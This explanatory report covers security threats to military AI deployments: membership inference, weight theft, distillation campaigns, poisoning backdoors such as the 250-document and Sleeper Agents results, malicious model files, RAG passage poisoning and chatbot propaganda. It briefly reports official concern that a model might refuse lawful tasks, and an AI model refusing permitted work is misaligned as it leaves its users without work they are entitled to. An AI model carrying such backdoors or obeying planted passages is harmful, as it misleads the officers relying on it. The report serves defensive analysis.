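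The attack is useful only if it finds members of the training data with very few false positives. If the ministry tests 10,000 memos and ten of them were in the training data, a false-positive rate of 10% produces 999 false alarms. Even if the attack also flagged all ten real members, the ministry would struggle to pick them out. At 0.1%, there would be about ten false alarms, and the ministry could investigate every case.

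The Likelihood Ratio Attack (LiRA) is one of the strongest known methods. The attacker trains many reference models similar to the target, some with the record in their training data and some without it. This shows how well a model predicts the record in each case. If $\ell$ is the target model's loss on the record, a number that is higher the more improbable the model finds the text, the attacker computes

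$$\Lambda = \frac{p(\ell \mid \text{record in training data})}{p(\ell \mid \text{record not in training data})}$$

and answers "member" when $\Lambda$ is large enough. Comparing a record with itself in this way matters, because a model finds a routine sentence probable whether or not it has seen it.

In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 models, each with 10 million to 1 billion weights, to test LiRA at a larger scale than anyone had before. They measured success mainly by the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen member gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-member. Guessing gives 0.5. With 128 reference models per attack and ordinary training, the AUC ranged from 0.547 to 0.699, and the largest model was among the hardest to attack, at 0.553. The AUC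 averages over all false-positive rates, so it can be low even when an attacker could identify a few records with confidence.

Membership inference methods that don't use reference models need less compute, but they often do no better than guessing. Earlier papers reported an AUC of about 0.8 for some of them. However, the non-member texts in those papers were written after the model's training had ended, so a method could score well just by recognising newer writing.

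In ordinary training, a model processes each example once. When Hayes and colleagues halved the data for a small model and went through it twice, the attack's AUC rose from 0.620 to 0.744. Armed forces that adapt a commercial model to their own files (fine-tuning) may face a similar risk, because the files are few and developers often repeat them. But *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models* (2026) reports, in one comparison, AUCs of only about 0.49 to 0.59 for older attacks on fine-tuned models. At a false-positive rate of 10%, those attacks identified 10% to 18% of the fine-tuning examples. The risk to a fine-tuned model is therefore probably real but hard to exploit with those methods.

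Hayes and colleagues found no correlation between the success of membership inference and extraction attacks, so a model that passes a test for one still needs a test for the other. The two attacks are nonetheless related. Wang and Luan note that Carlini's team turned extraction into a membership problem, because someone who can recognise training text can pick it out of a model's output.

### A limit on every membership attack

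Differential privacy limits how well any membership attack can work, including attacks that nobody has invented yet. During training, software caps the influence of each record on the weights and adds random noise, so that the finished model would probably have been much the same without any one record. Formally, let *D* and *D′* be two sets of training data that differ in one record, and let *M* be the training procedure. For every set *S* of possible outcomes,

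$$P[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\, P[M(D') \in S] + \delta$$

where ε sets the strength of the guarantee, with smaller values being stronger, and δ is a small allowance for failure. If *S* is the set of models for which the attacker's test answers "member", the probability on the left is the true-positive rate and the one on the right is the false-positive rate. Therefore

$$\text{true-positive rate} \le e^{\varepsilon} \times \text{false-positive rate} + \delta$$

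At a false-positive rate of 0.1% and a δ close to zero, an attacker can find at most 0.27% of members when ε = 1, which is hardly better than guessing. The limit rises to 5.5% when ε = 4 and reaches 100% at about ε = 6.9. Beyond that it rules nothing out, and at ε = 8 the formula gives 298%. A buyer who isn't told the value of ε therefore learns little from the claim that a model was "trained with differential privacy".

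The guarantee also applies to individual records, so it is weaker for a fact that appears in several of them. If a code name appears in eight reports and training used ε = 1, the guarantee for all eight together is only ε = 8. Whoever prepares the data has to find and merge repeated secrets before training, or treat all the reports about one operation as a single record. Stronger guarantees need more noise, which usually makes the model less accurate.

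### Passages the user may not see

A document store is usually a better place for secrets than a model's weights, because ordinary software can check who may read each file. The software has to make this check before the search.

Suppose the logistics officer asks her assistant which roads the division will use next week. The store also contains plans for a raid, which she isn't cleared to see. The search software compares her question with every passage, and these four are the closest:

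| Passage | Similarity to the question | May she read it? |
|---|---|---|
| Raid plan: route | 0.91 | No |
| Raid plan: timings | 0.88 | No |
| Road repair notice | 0.74 | Yes |
| Convoy order | 0.70 | Yes |

One design gives the model the best two passages and tells it not to reveal restricted material. The raid plan is then in the model's input and can influence every token of the answer. The model might paraphrase the plan or advise her to avoid a certain road on Thursday. If it refuses, she can try a jailbreak.

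Another design searches everything and removes forbidden passages before the model runs. This keeps the raid plan out of the answer, but it also removes both search results, so the assistant cannot answer the question about the convoy. An empty reply to such an ordinary question also suggests to the user that there is something she is not allowed to see.

The sound design first works out *A(u)*, the set of passages that user *u* may read, and searches only that set:

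$$\text{results} = \underset{d \,\in\, A(u)}{\text{top-}k}\; \text{similarity}(q, d)$$

Here *q* is her question and *k* is the number of passages the model receives. With *k* = 2, she gets the repair notice and the convoy order, just as she would if the raid plan didn't exist.

Permission checks can still fail if the software searches with a shared account's permissions instead of the officer's own, or if hers are out of date because she changed jobs after someone built the index. It is also easy to forget to restrict saved answers. If a cleared colleague has the assistant summarise the raid plan and files the summary without the plan's restrictions, the officer's next search may find it. Even correct permissions don't stop an injected instruction from making an agent send out passages that its user is allowed to read.

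### Secrets typed into the wrong system

Permissions on the store don't protect a passage once someone copies it into another system. GenAI.mil can hold data only up to IL5, so pasting a secret order into it is a leak, even though the department runs the portal and wants people to use it. Pasting the order into a public chatbot is worse, because the text goes to a company that may keep it, train on it or pass it on, depending on its terms.

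Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of its users' requests to Claude and used the answers to train its own models. One of those users was an IT operator handling data from an agency linked to Russia's Ministry of Defence, and the forwarded text included working credentials for a Russian government database. Another Chinese company, Moonshot, did the same with requests from a user who was probably affiliated with the Chinese military and who had uploaded surveillance footage of one person, some of it from cameras outside military facilities. Both users thought they were using a Chinese model, but their text was sent to an American company.

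These attributions come from Anthropic, which competes with both companies. But any service between a user and a model can copy what passes through it. Anthropic also reports that the Chinese firm Xiaomi saved its users' conversations and replayed them to Claude. Many of the conversations had come through routing services that people in the United States and Europe commonly use, although Anthropic found no sign that Americans' data was exposed. An American sergeant who tries a free model through such a service may not know which countries his text will pass through.

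Deleting the conversation does not remove copies that already exist elsewhere. The Russian agency can change its password, but a military staff that has leaked the date of an operation may have to reschedule it.

### When harmless facts add up to a secret

Permission checks compare one document with one reader. They miss aggregation, in which facts that the reader is allowed to see combine into something classified, as in the example of the struggling units from Broadcom's Garrett Lee. American classification rules have long recognised the problem. Executive Order 13526 of 2009 allowed officials to classify a compilation of unclassified items if together they revealed a sensitive connection that was not otherwise apparent. If *L* is the level of classification, then for some facts *a*, *b* and *c*

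$$L(\{a,b,c\}) > \max\,(L(a), L(b), L(c))$$

and a system that checks only the terms on the right will let the secret through.

Three separate unclassified notices might show that a brigade has cancelled all leave in March, that its medics have ordered a vaccine soldiers need in only one part of the world, and that a port has reserved cranes for the ninth. A model that receives all three can reveal roughly where the brigade is going and when. Intelligence analysts have always combined facts this way, but they had to find the notices first. An AI assistant finds them in seconds, including for someone using a stolen password.

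A filter on the answers would need a list of the secrets to block. A list of planned deployments is itself secret, so a system at IL5 can't hold it. The department could limit each person to the data their job requires, but the logistics officer's job is to combine data. It could also watch for suspicious sets of questions, but a patient intruder would ask about vaccines this week and cranes the next, perhaps from another account. Aggregation is probably the hardest of these leaks to prevent, and the realistic choice may be to move some combinations of unclassified data to a classified network.

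### Theft of the weights

A model's weights are files, and anyone who copies them can run the model without its owner's filters or logs and attack it in private. Ahmed and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model, reproduced the entire first Harry Potter novel almost word for word. The researchers could do this because they controlled how the software chose each token, which a commercial service doesn't allow. Someone who stole a model fine-tuned on military files could extract its memorised text in the same way.

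*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, identifies 38 ways to steal weights, from bribing staff to exploiting unknown software flaws. It also defines five security levels, each based on the kind of attacker a developer could probably stop.

| Level | Attacker that the developer can probably stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets |
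| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| 4 | Leading state services in their routine operations |
| 5 | The most capable state services when the model is a top priority |

By this scale a military model needs level 4 at least. It needs level 5 if a major power wants it badly enough, and a model that helps to plan operations would be an obvious candidate. (Section 1513 of the defence authorisation act for 2026, on protecting weights, belongs with the rules for approving military systems.)

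The size of a model's files helps the defender a little, because large files take longer to copy over a network. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. Sending that over a connection of 100 megabits per second takes about 22 hours. If the owner limits outgoing traffic to 1 megabit per second, which is still enough for a lot of text, it takes about 93 days, and someone has a chance to notice the transfer. The limit does not stop an employee from carrying the files out on a disk.

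### Copying a model through its answers

Distillation produces an imitation of a model without touching its weights. The copier sends a "teacher" model a large number of questions *x*, saves its answers *y*, and trains a "student" model to make those answers probable by minimising

$$-\sum_{(x,\,y)} \log P_{\text{student}}(y \mid x)$$

Developers routinely distil their own models, training smaller and cheaper versions on the original's outputs. The dispute is about distilling a competitor's model against that company's terms. Copiers particularly want the reasoning trace, the working that a model writes out before its answer, because the new model can learn the steps from it as well as the result.

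In February Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. OpenAI made a similar complaint about DeepSeek in a letter to a congressional committee, dated 12 February, according to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*. In late June Anthropic accused Alibaba of the "largest known distillation attack", as Uren (2026), in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, reported. Anthropic's September report attributed these campaigns to Chinese companies:

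| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 |

The total is about twelve times the February figure, though the periods and companies differ. Anthropic also named SenseTime, which it says bought transcripts from data vendors, and MiniMax, which it says used a shell company to resell access to American models. Transcripts are hard to control because the original user may be an honest customer. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) also describes this trade as the part that is hard to stop.

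The American government supports the accusation. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), a joint advisory, names five of the seven companies Anthropic accused and adds StepFun. It calls distillation the core of these companies' development and says that the Chinese government probably knew. It also says that DeepSeek copied GPT-5, among other models, between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. But R1 came out in early 2025 and GPT-5 that August, so at least that part of the chronology can't be right. China rejects the allegations, according to Tom's Hardware. Computer Weekly adds that the American developers are themselves accused of training on other people's data without permission, which is a fair point about their consistency but doesn't make the copying any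 less likely.

Defences seem to make copying harder but don't stop it. Anthropic now shows a summary of Claude's reasoning instead of the full trace, uses classifiers to detect copying and can demand proof of identity. One company responded by testing more than 12,000 requests, each using a different technique to extract the reasoning. Most failed, and the company built a larger campaign on the ones that worked. Zhipu gave up on copying Fable's cyber skills and switched to an older Claude model and another American company's model, which it thought had weaker safeguards. Anthropic saw no attempts against Mythos 5, which the general public can't use.

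The advisory recommends subtly altering the answers given to suspected copiers so that the answers are less useful for training. This could work, but a customer who is wrongly suspected would get worse answers without being told. An armed force that uses a commercial model should ask whether its traffic is exempt.

In *Mind the Gap*, Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker (2024) concluded from attacks like these that controlling the release of weights is futile. They argued that an adversary can use a model's answers alone to infer whether a record was in the training data, extract that data and copy the model, so armed forces may have to keep their systems and personal data entirely separate from commercial foundation models. They were right that copying would be a serious problem, but the membership attacks have turned out to be weak, and extraction works best on widely copied text. A copy trained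 on a model's answers also only approximates the original, whereas stolen weights would give an adversary the whole model at once.

Copied commercial models matter to armed forces mainly because of the capabilities rivals gain. Anthropic warns that the original's safeguards don't carry over to the copy, and that the copied capabilities can end up in military and surveillance systems. Many of the leading Chinese models are open-weight, so other countries can obtain those capabilities too. Attackers may also use a copy for practice, since Wang and Luan note that a copied model can help them recover training data and design hostile inputs for the original.

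Copying a model that runs only on a closed military network would be much harder. The smallest campaign in Anthropic's table used 400,000 exchanges and more than 1,500 accounts. Anthropic says that fewer exchanges can also bring large gains, but an insider would still have to ask many questions under his own name.

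## Poisoned training data and compromised suppliers

An adversary who can't steal a military model may still be able to corrupt it before delivery, either by planting material in the training data (data poisoning) or by breaking into one of the companies that supply the model and its software.

### How a backdoor gets into a model

Developers begin with pre-training, in which the model learns from an enormous collection of text, mostly from the web. An attacker can publish documents where the developer's software is likely to collect them. Each document contains a trigger phrase, such as the name of an exercise, followed by the kind of text the attacker wants the finished model to write.

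When training reaches one of these documents, the software adjusts the weights so that the attacker's text becomes slightly more probable after the trigger. Clean documents don't contain the trigger, so they do little to reverse the change, but they do teach the model to write normally everywhere else. If *x* is an ordinary input, *t* the trigger and *b* the behaviour the attacker wants, a successful backdoor gives

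$$P(b \mid x, t) \approx 1 \quad \text{and} \quad P(b \mid x) \approx 0$$

The backdoor stays dormant until its trigger appears in the input, so the model passes ordinary tests, which don't contain the trigger. A virus scanner also finds nothing, because the backdoor consists of slight differences in the values of the model's weights rather than a separate piece of code.

A closed network doesn't prevent this attack, since the attacker needs no connection to the model. The trigger could arrive in a contractor's report, or the logistics officer could type it herself when the exercise begins. Testers are unlikely to find the trigger by guessing. Three words from a vocabulary of 10,000 give $10^{12}$ possibilities, and trying them all at 1,000 a second would take about 32 years.

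An attacker can use the same mechanism during fine-tuning, where the dataset is much smaller and often comes from outside contractors, whom an intelligence service could infiltrate. Khlaaf and colleagues point to the people who score a model's answers during fine-tuning. Their scores steer the training, so a hostile scorer could make the model worse at chosen subjects without writing any of the training text.

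### The 250-document experiment

Earlier research on poisoned pre-training assumed that an attacker controlled a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%. Under that assumption, large models would be hard to poison, because 0.1% of 260 billion training tokens is roughly 155,000 documents of the length used in the experiment described here.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to make a model write gibberish after a trigger and normal text otherwise. The team, mostly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights each. Each poisoned document consisted of some ordinary text, the trigger (the word "SUDO" in angle brackets) and several hundred random tokens.

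The team measured success by perplexity, which for a text of *n* tokens with probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_n$ is

$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p_i\right)$$

Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely options for each next token, so gibberish scores very high. The team counted an attack as successful if perplexity rose by more than 50 after the trigger. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 for every model size, while 100 documents were too few.

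Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the standard training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The largest model was trained on over 20 times as much clean text but was no harder to poison. One likely reason is that larger models learn more from each example, which makes up for the dilution.

The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share in two other experiments. In one, the team resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights, and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. In the other, they fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests when the trigger followed them, and repeated some of this with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. Increasing the clean fine-tuning data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 made little difference. Llama still did about as well on standard tests, and strings that resembled the trigger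 rarely set off the backdoor, so a tester who guessed nearly the right trigger would probably not notice the backdoor.

Only the gibberish experiment supports the figure of 250 documents. Gibberish is fairly harmless because an officer who received a page of it would stop using the assistant and report the fault. Subtly distorted readiness reports would do far more damage, and nobody knows how many documents it would take to make a model produce them. The largest model tested was also small by commercial standards, so applying the same number to larger models is an extrapolation.

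Souly and colleagues put the poisoned documents directly into the training data, whereas a real attacker would have to get them past the developer's filters. They did not test whether the backdoor survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant, and they describe earlier evidence on this as inconclusive. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor that made the model switch to German. An attacker who expected this weakening could publish thousands of documents instead of hundreds, which would still be cheap for a state.

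### Finding a backdoor afterwards

*Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic, made many people take the problem seriously. The team trained models to have backdoors. One wrote secure code if its instructions gave the year as 2023 and inserted flaws if the year was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove such backdoors, and training on attacks meant to expose them taught some models to recognise the trigger more precisely. Because the researchers controlled the training, they did not show that an outsider could plant the same behaviour by putting poisoned data on the web.

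Detection has since improved. Within months, another Anthropic team built probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal values as it runs. The probes detected when the original backdoored models were about to misbehave, with an AUC above 0.99. The team cautioned that backdoors that arise in other ways might be harder to detect. A probe also reacts only when the trigger is present, so it can monitor a system in use but can't certify a model beforehand.

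In February 2026 a Microsoft team published *The Trigger in the Haystack*, which describes a scanner that detects backdoored models without the trigger being known in advance. Such models tend to memorise some of their poisoned examples, so the scanner gets a model to reproduce training text, searches that text for possible triggers and tests each one for signs of a backdoor. It detected 36 of 41 models with backdoors that produced a fixed output and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It works less well if the output varies, as it would if the backdoor made a model write subtly dishonest reports. It also requires access to the model's weights, so an armed force could scan an open-weight model itself but would have to rely on the supplier to scan a rented one.

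### From the model file to the update

A model is distributed as one or more files, and a file can be dangerous even if the weights in it are sound. Many developers have saved models with pickle, Python's standard way of storing objects. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the saved objects, and these can include calls to other functions on the computer. An attacker can therefore add an instruction that starts a program of their choice. The program runs when someone loads the file, before they use the model.

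In February 2025 the security firm ReversingLabs reported two such files on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models. Code at the start of each file opened a connection through which an outsider could control the computer. The rest of each file was broken, so loading failed, but only after the code had run. The fault also kept the site's scanner from flagging either file as unsafe. Hugging Face removed both within a day of the report. ReversingLabs thought the files looked more like a trial than an attack on a particular victim.

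The remedy is a format such as safetensors, which stores only the numbers and a description of how to arrange them. PyTorch, the software most researchers use to build and run models, now refuses most pickle instructions by default, but in 2025 its maintainers disclosed that a crafted file could bypass this restriction in older versions. A safe format does not protect against a backdoor in the weights.

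The software libraries around a model can carry malicious code too. In December 2024, attackers tampered with the automated process that builds releases of Ultralytics, a popular image-recognition library, and added a cryptocurrency miner. The public source code remained clean, so reviewing it would not have revealed the miner in the released package.

The next company in the chain is the host. A customer who holds the model's files can compute a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters even one byte, and compare it with the developer's. This shows whether someone swapped a file in transit, but not whether it was already poisoned when the developer computed the hash. A customer who rents the model never sees the files and has to trust the host to check them.

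Updates can reintroduce any of these problems. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how Claude is updated on military systems. Anthropic can't patch a deployed model like ordinary software, so it trains a new one to replace the old one entirely. Before anyone uses the new model, cloud companies and the department test it with prompts that imitate real work and compare its behaviour with earlier results. These tests should catch a model that has become less reliable or refuses more tasks, but they would probably miss a well-designed backdoor because the testers don't know the trigger.

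### Whether armed forces need models of their own

Khlaaf and colleagues argue that a commercial model brings all these weaknesses into every military system that uses it. Their main concern is traceability, which means documenting every part of a system from its origin. Armed forces expect it of safety-critical equipment so that they can show nobody compromised the equipment during development. Developers of commercial models can't provide it because they train on web text from unknown authors and rely on many workers whom the customer can't identify. Khlaaf and colleagues add that anyone can study the commercial models on which military versions are built, and that an attack on one model often works on others. They also quote the US Navy's chief information officer, who warned that commercial models were "not recommended for operational use cases".

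They write that separate military systems "may" be necessary, but *New AI Now Paper Highlights Risks of Commercial AI* (2024), a summary from the AI Now Institute, where two of them worked, says such systems "will be necessary". In the paper, they ask governments to assess whether exclusive military models are feasible and more accurate. They also acknowledge that such models would still make mistakes and could still leak their training data.

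Cost is an obvious objection. Ben Cottier and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the largest training runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027. The department's 2025 agreement with Anthropic was worth up to $200 million over two years. The American defence budget could pay for a billion-dollar model, but the department would also need scarce engineers and would have to repeat the work as commercial models improved. Most allied countries couldn't afford such a model.

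A separate model would probably also be less capable. According to Anthropic's account of a February 2026 meeting, which the government didn't dispute, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities". A model gets its general skill with language from a vast range of text, which the department's own files can't replace. If the department added web text to make up the difference, it would collect many of the same poisoned pages as everyone else, and the results of Souly and colleagues suggest that adding more clean military text wouldn't dilute their effect. Khlaaf and colleagues argue that narrow models built for one military purpose can do better at it. Their argument is strong for a system that recognises vehicles in photographs, whose makers can document every image, but weaker for an assistant that must handle whatever the staff ask.

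Isolation offers much of the benefit of a separate model at a lower price. In the California case, Anthropic's head of public-sector business gave evidence that the company can't see the department's prompts to Claude, and can't alter a deployed model or shut it down. The government didn't rebut this evidence and relied on part of it. Isolation should therefore prevent the developer from seeing staff's questions or interfering during an operation, but it can't remove a backdoor that was in the weights from the start.

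None of the three replies refutes the traceability argument. An intermediate option is a model whose developer publishes its training data, as the makers of Pythia did. The department could search that data for suspicious documents, but so could an attacker, and such open models have been weaker than the best commercial ones. For most staff work, an isolated commercial model with tight limits on its tools is probably the better choice. The case for a narrow and fully documented model is much stronger for targeting, where one wrong answer at a time the enemy chooses could kill people.

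### The designation of Anthropic

A supplier is a risk in the technical sense if someone could use its product to spy on a system or sabotage it. The designation of Anthropic as a "supply-chain risk" was a legal act that let the department exclude the company from certain contracts. Negotiations over putting Claude on GenAI.mil had stalled over Anthropic's limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. On 24 February 2026 Hegseth threatened either to designate the company or to invoke the Defense Production Act, which would have treated it as essential to national security and compelled it to supply Claude without those limits. He announced the designation on 27 February, and the department formally imposed it in March under two laws.

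In a four-page memorandum giving the government's reasons, Emil Michael wrote that AI models were easy to manipulate, that Anthropic might disable or change Claude during a military operation, and that the department would depend on a "black box controlled by a hostile party". He also objected to Anthropic's contract terms, its dealings with the press and what he described as a demand for a role in approving operations. There is a real concern behind this, because a commander can't have a model refuse a lawful task in the middle of a battle, and the developer largely decides in training what its model will refuse.

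Anthropic replied that it had stated its limits openly in a contract and could not technically enforce them on the department's systems. It considered Claude too unreliable for autonomous killing, and thought existing law did not address the surveillance that AI makes possible. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

The two laws led to separate cases with opposite results:

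| | California case | Washington case |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
| Key words of the definition | an adversary may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a system | a person may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Court | Federal district court | D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court |
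| Ruling | 27 August: unlawful | 25 September: lawful, by two votes to one |

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the law was aimed at covert acts such as hacking, not a public argument over contract terms. By then the government had backed away from its claim that Anthropic could access deployed models, and had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model. Its remaining argument was that it could not trust the company. Lin doubted that officials feared sabotage, because Michael had told Amodei on 4 March that they were "very close" to a deal, and the government was still discussing the use of Anthropic's Mythos model.

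Lin also ruled that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism, in breach of the First Amendment, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. According to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*, she thought Anthropic could have "readily dispelled" the department's misunderstanding of its technology. The government conceded that Hegseth had no legal basis for ordering every military contractor to stop all business with Anthropic. Lin left the department free to choose another supplier.

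In Washington the majority held that the second law requires no malice. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the judges as saying that the question was what Anthropic does, "not why Anthropic does it". They noted that Anthropic admits to building restrictions into Claude, and found it reasonable to fear that the company might use the same means to block work the department thought its contract allowed. They did not dispute the California ruling and saw no reason to doubt Anthropic's good intentions. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, explains that the court relied on Anthropic's control over training, its theoretical ability to supply updates, and past refusals, which Anthropic had since resolved. In the one refusal that Lin discusses, the Centers for Disease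 Control and Prevention had been using the commercial version of Claude, not the government one.

The majority was right that any developer that trains a model can shape it in ways a customer may not detect. But that includes OpenAI and Google, so it can't explain why Anthropic in particular was a risk. The government's case rests on a prediction about what Anthropic would do with that power, and neither court had evidence that the company had sabotaged anything. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer ask whether a logistics contractor that refuses to send staff into a war zone without protection would now count as a supply-chain risk too. CCIA, a trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, makes a similar complaint about the wider definition in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026).

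On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Such requests usually fail, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks this one will probably succeed because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, the department can keep removing Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in their work for the department. The ruling still allows other federal agencies to use it. Some contractors may have to find out where Claude is in the products they supply, including products they bought from other companies.

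## False documents and altered images at the time of use

A sound model from an honest supplier can still mislead the logistics officer if someone has falsified its inputs. The attacker only has to plant a false document where the search will find it, or alter an image that the model has to interpret, and doesn't need to give the model an instruction or change its weights.

### Writing a passage that the search will find

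An enemy agent might want the officer's AI assistant to say that a damaged bridge can carry tanks. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng et al., 2024) sets out two conditions that a planted passage must meet and measures how often such passages work.

The retrieval condition is that the passage must be among the *k* passages that the software gives the model. If *Q* is the question, *P* the planted passage and $T_k$ the genuine passage that currently ranks *k*-th, this requires

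$$\text{similarity}(Q, P) > \text{similarity}(Q, T_k)$$

The generation condition is that the model must give the false answer when *P* is its only source.

These conditions can conflict. A copy of the question would rank first but contain no answer, while a convincing report from an engineer might be worded too differently from the officer's question to rank highly. The team therefore joined a text that matches the question to one that states the false answer as fact. An LLM wrote the false statement in fewer than three attempts on average. The simulated attacker could neither read the document store nor query the model that used it.

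The team tested this on three public collections of 2.7 million to 8.8 million passages. They chose 100 questions for each collection and planted five passages per question. The search gave the model, Google's PaLM 2, the five closest passages. Without an attack, the model answered 70% to 83% of the questions correctly. The table shows how often it gave the attacker's answer with the planted passages in place.

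| Planted text | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 3% | 6% | 2% |
| The false statement alone | 69% | 100% | 57% |
| An instruction to give the false answer | 62% | 93% | 71% |
| Matching text and false statement | 97% | 99% | 91% |

The false statement was effective on its own, so a clerk who files a plausible lie has a fair chance of succeeding without any special technique.

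The test favoured the attacker in one respect, because the number of planted passages equalled the number retrieved. On Natural Questions, about 96% of what the model received was false, so it rarely had a genuine passage for comparison. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) argues that the attack works only when planted passages outnumber correct ones in the search results, and proposes CorruptRAG, which needs only one planted passage. *ToxicRAG* (2026), another single-passage attack, matched or beat earlier methods in all twelve combinations of model and collection, by up to 11 percentage points. These results came from single runs, with no claim of statistical significance. Some of the older attacks ranked higher in the search but changed fewer answers, so how a passage is written seems to matter as well as where it ranks.

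A military document store may be easier to poison than these collections. Wikipedia mentions a famous fact on many pages, but a division may hold only one recent report on a particular bridge, so two false reports would outnumber the accurate one.

Filters can remove planted passages, but they also remove genuine ones. *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks* (2025) tested TrustRAG, a rival detector, on Natural Questions. It caught 94% of PoisonedRAG's passages, but its false-alarm rate was 55%, and 21% even when there was no attack. *RAGuard* (2026) reports a better trade-off. Training the search model on attacks cut their success rate only from 10.1% to 7.2%, but a filter that removes the most influential passage from suspicious results stopped every attack in the test. At the heaviest level of poisoning, the filter reduced a measure of how many relevant passages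 reached the top five from 0.318 to 0.274. Its success may not hold against adaptive attacks, which defeated the injection defences. *GuardRAG* (2026) sensibly measures accuracy and the share of genuine passages lost alongside attack success, since a filter that discards the only genuine report on the bridge leaves the officer without an answer.

### Propaganda written for chatbots

An assistant that searches the web is using a document store that anyone can add to. The Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites, published 3.6 million articles in 2024. NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, argues that the network is aimed more at chatbots than at human readers. Its March 2025 report, *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025), found that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false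 claims 33% of the time. According to Gizmodo, the chatbots debunked the claims in 48% of answers and gave no real response in 18%.

Seven months later, *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) reported a much lower figure. From Manchester and Bern, the researchers asked four chatbots 13 questions and collected 416 answers. Only 5% of the answers supported a false claim, and 8% cited a Pravda site, usually with a warning or alongside a denial.

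Five of the 13 questions came from NewsGuard's own list, so the choice of claims explains only part of the gap. Wording probably explains more. NewsGuard used neutral, leading and openly manipulative prompts, while the academics asked plain yes-or-no questions. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025), a study for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a think tank, found that chatbots cited Russian state-linked sources in 11% of answers to neutral questions and 24% of answers to manipulative ones, according to The Insider. Scoring also differed. Alyukov and colleagues counted only answers that confirmed a claim, and they accuse NewsGuard of including answers that flagged the claim as disinformation. NewsGuard had not published its full set of prompts or its scoring rules, so outsiders could not check.

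The academics attribute most of the Pravda citations to "data voids", subjects that reliable outlets hardly cover. All 34 Pravda links came from narrow questions, such as whether the Pentagon supervises 13 biological laboratories in Armenia, and none came from the three questions about well-known claims. The network may not be to blame for every false answer, because Gemini gave about two-thirds of them but never cited a Pravda site.

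Two studies from 2026 found higher rates. Demos, a British think tank, tested five models on claims from a fake human rights organisation under EU sanctions. *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* (Nilsson-Julien, 2026) reports that 16.6% of answers treated the claims as legitimate or endorsed them. OpenAI objected that the tested model of its own had since been retired and had never been the public ChatGPT. For *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), GDI deliberately chose questions that only Kremlin-aligned sites answered, and found that Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large repeated the claims about 70% of the time.

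| Study | Questions | What the study counted | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi and Blachez | False claims in neutral, leading and manipulative wording | False claim repeated | 33% |
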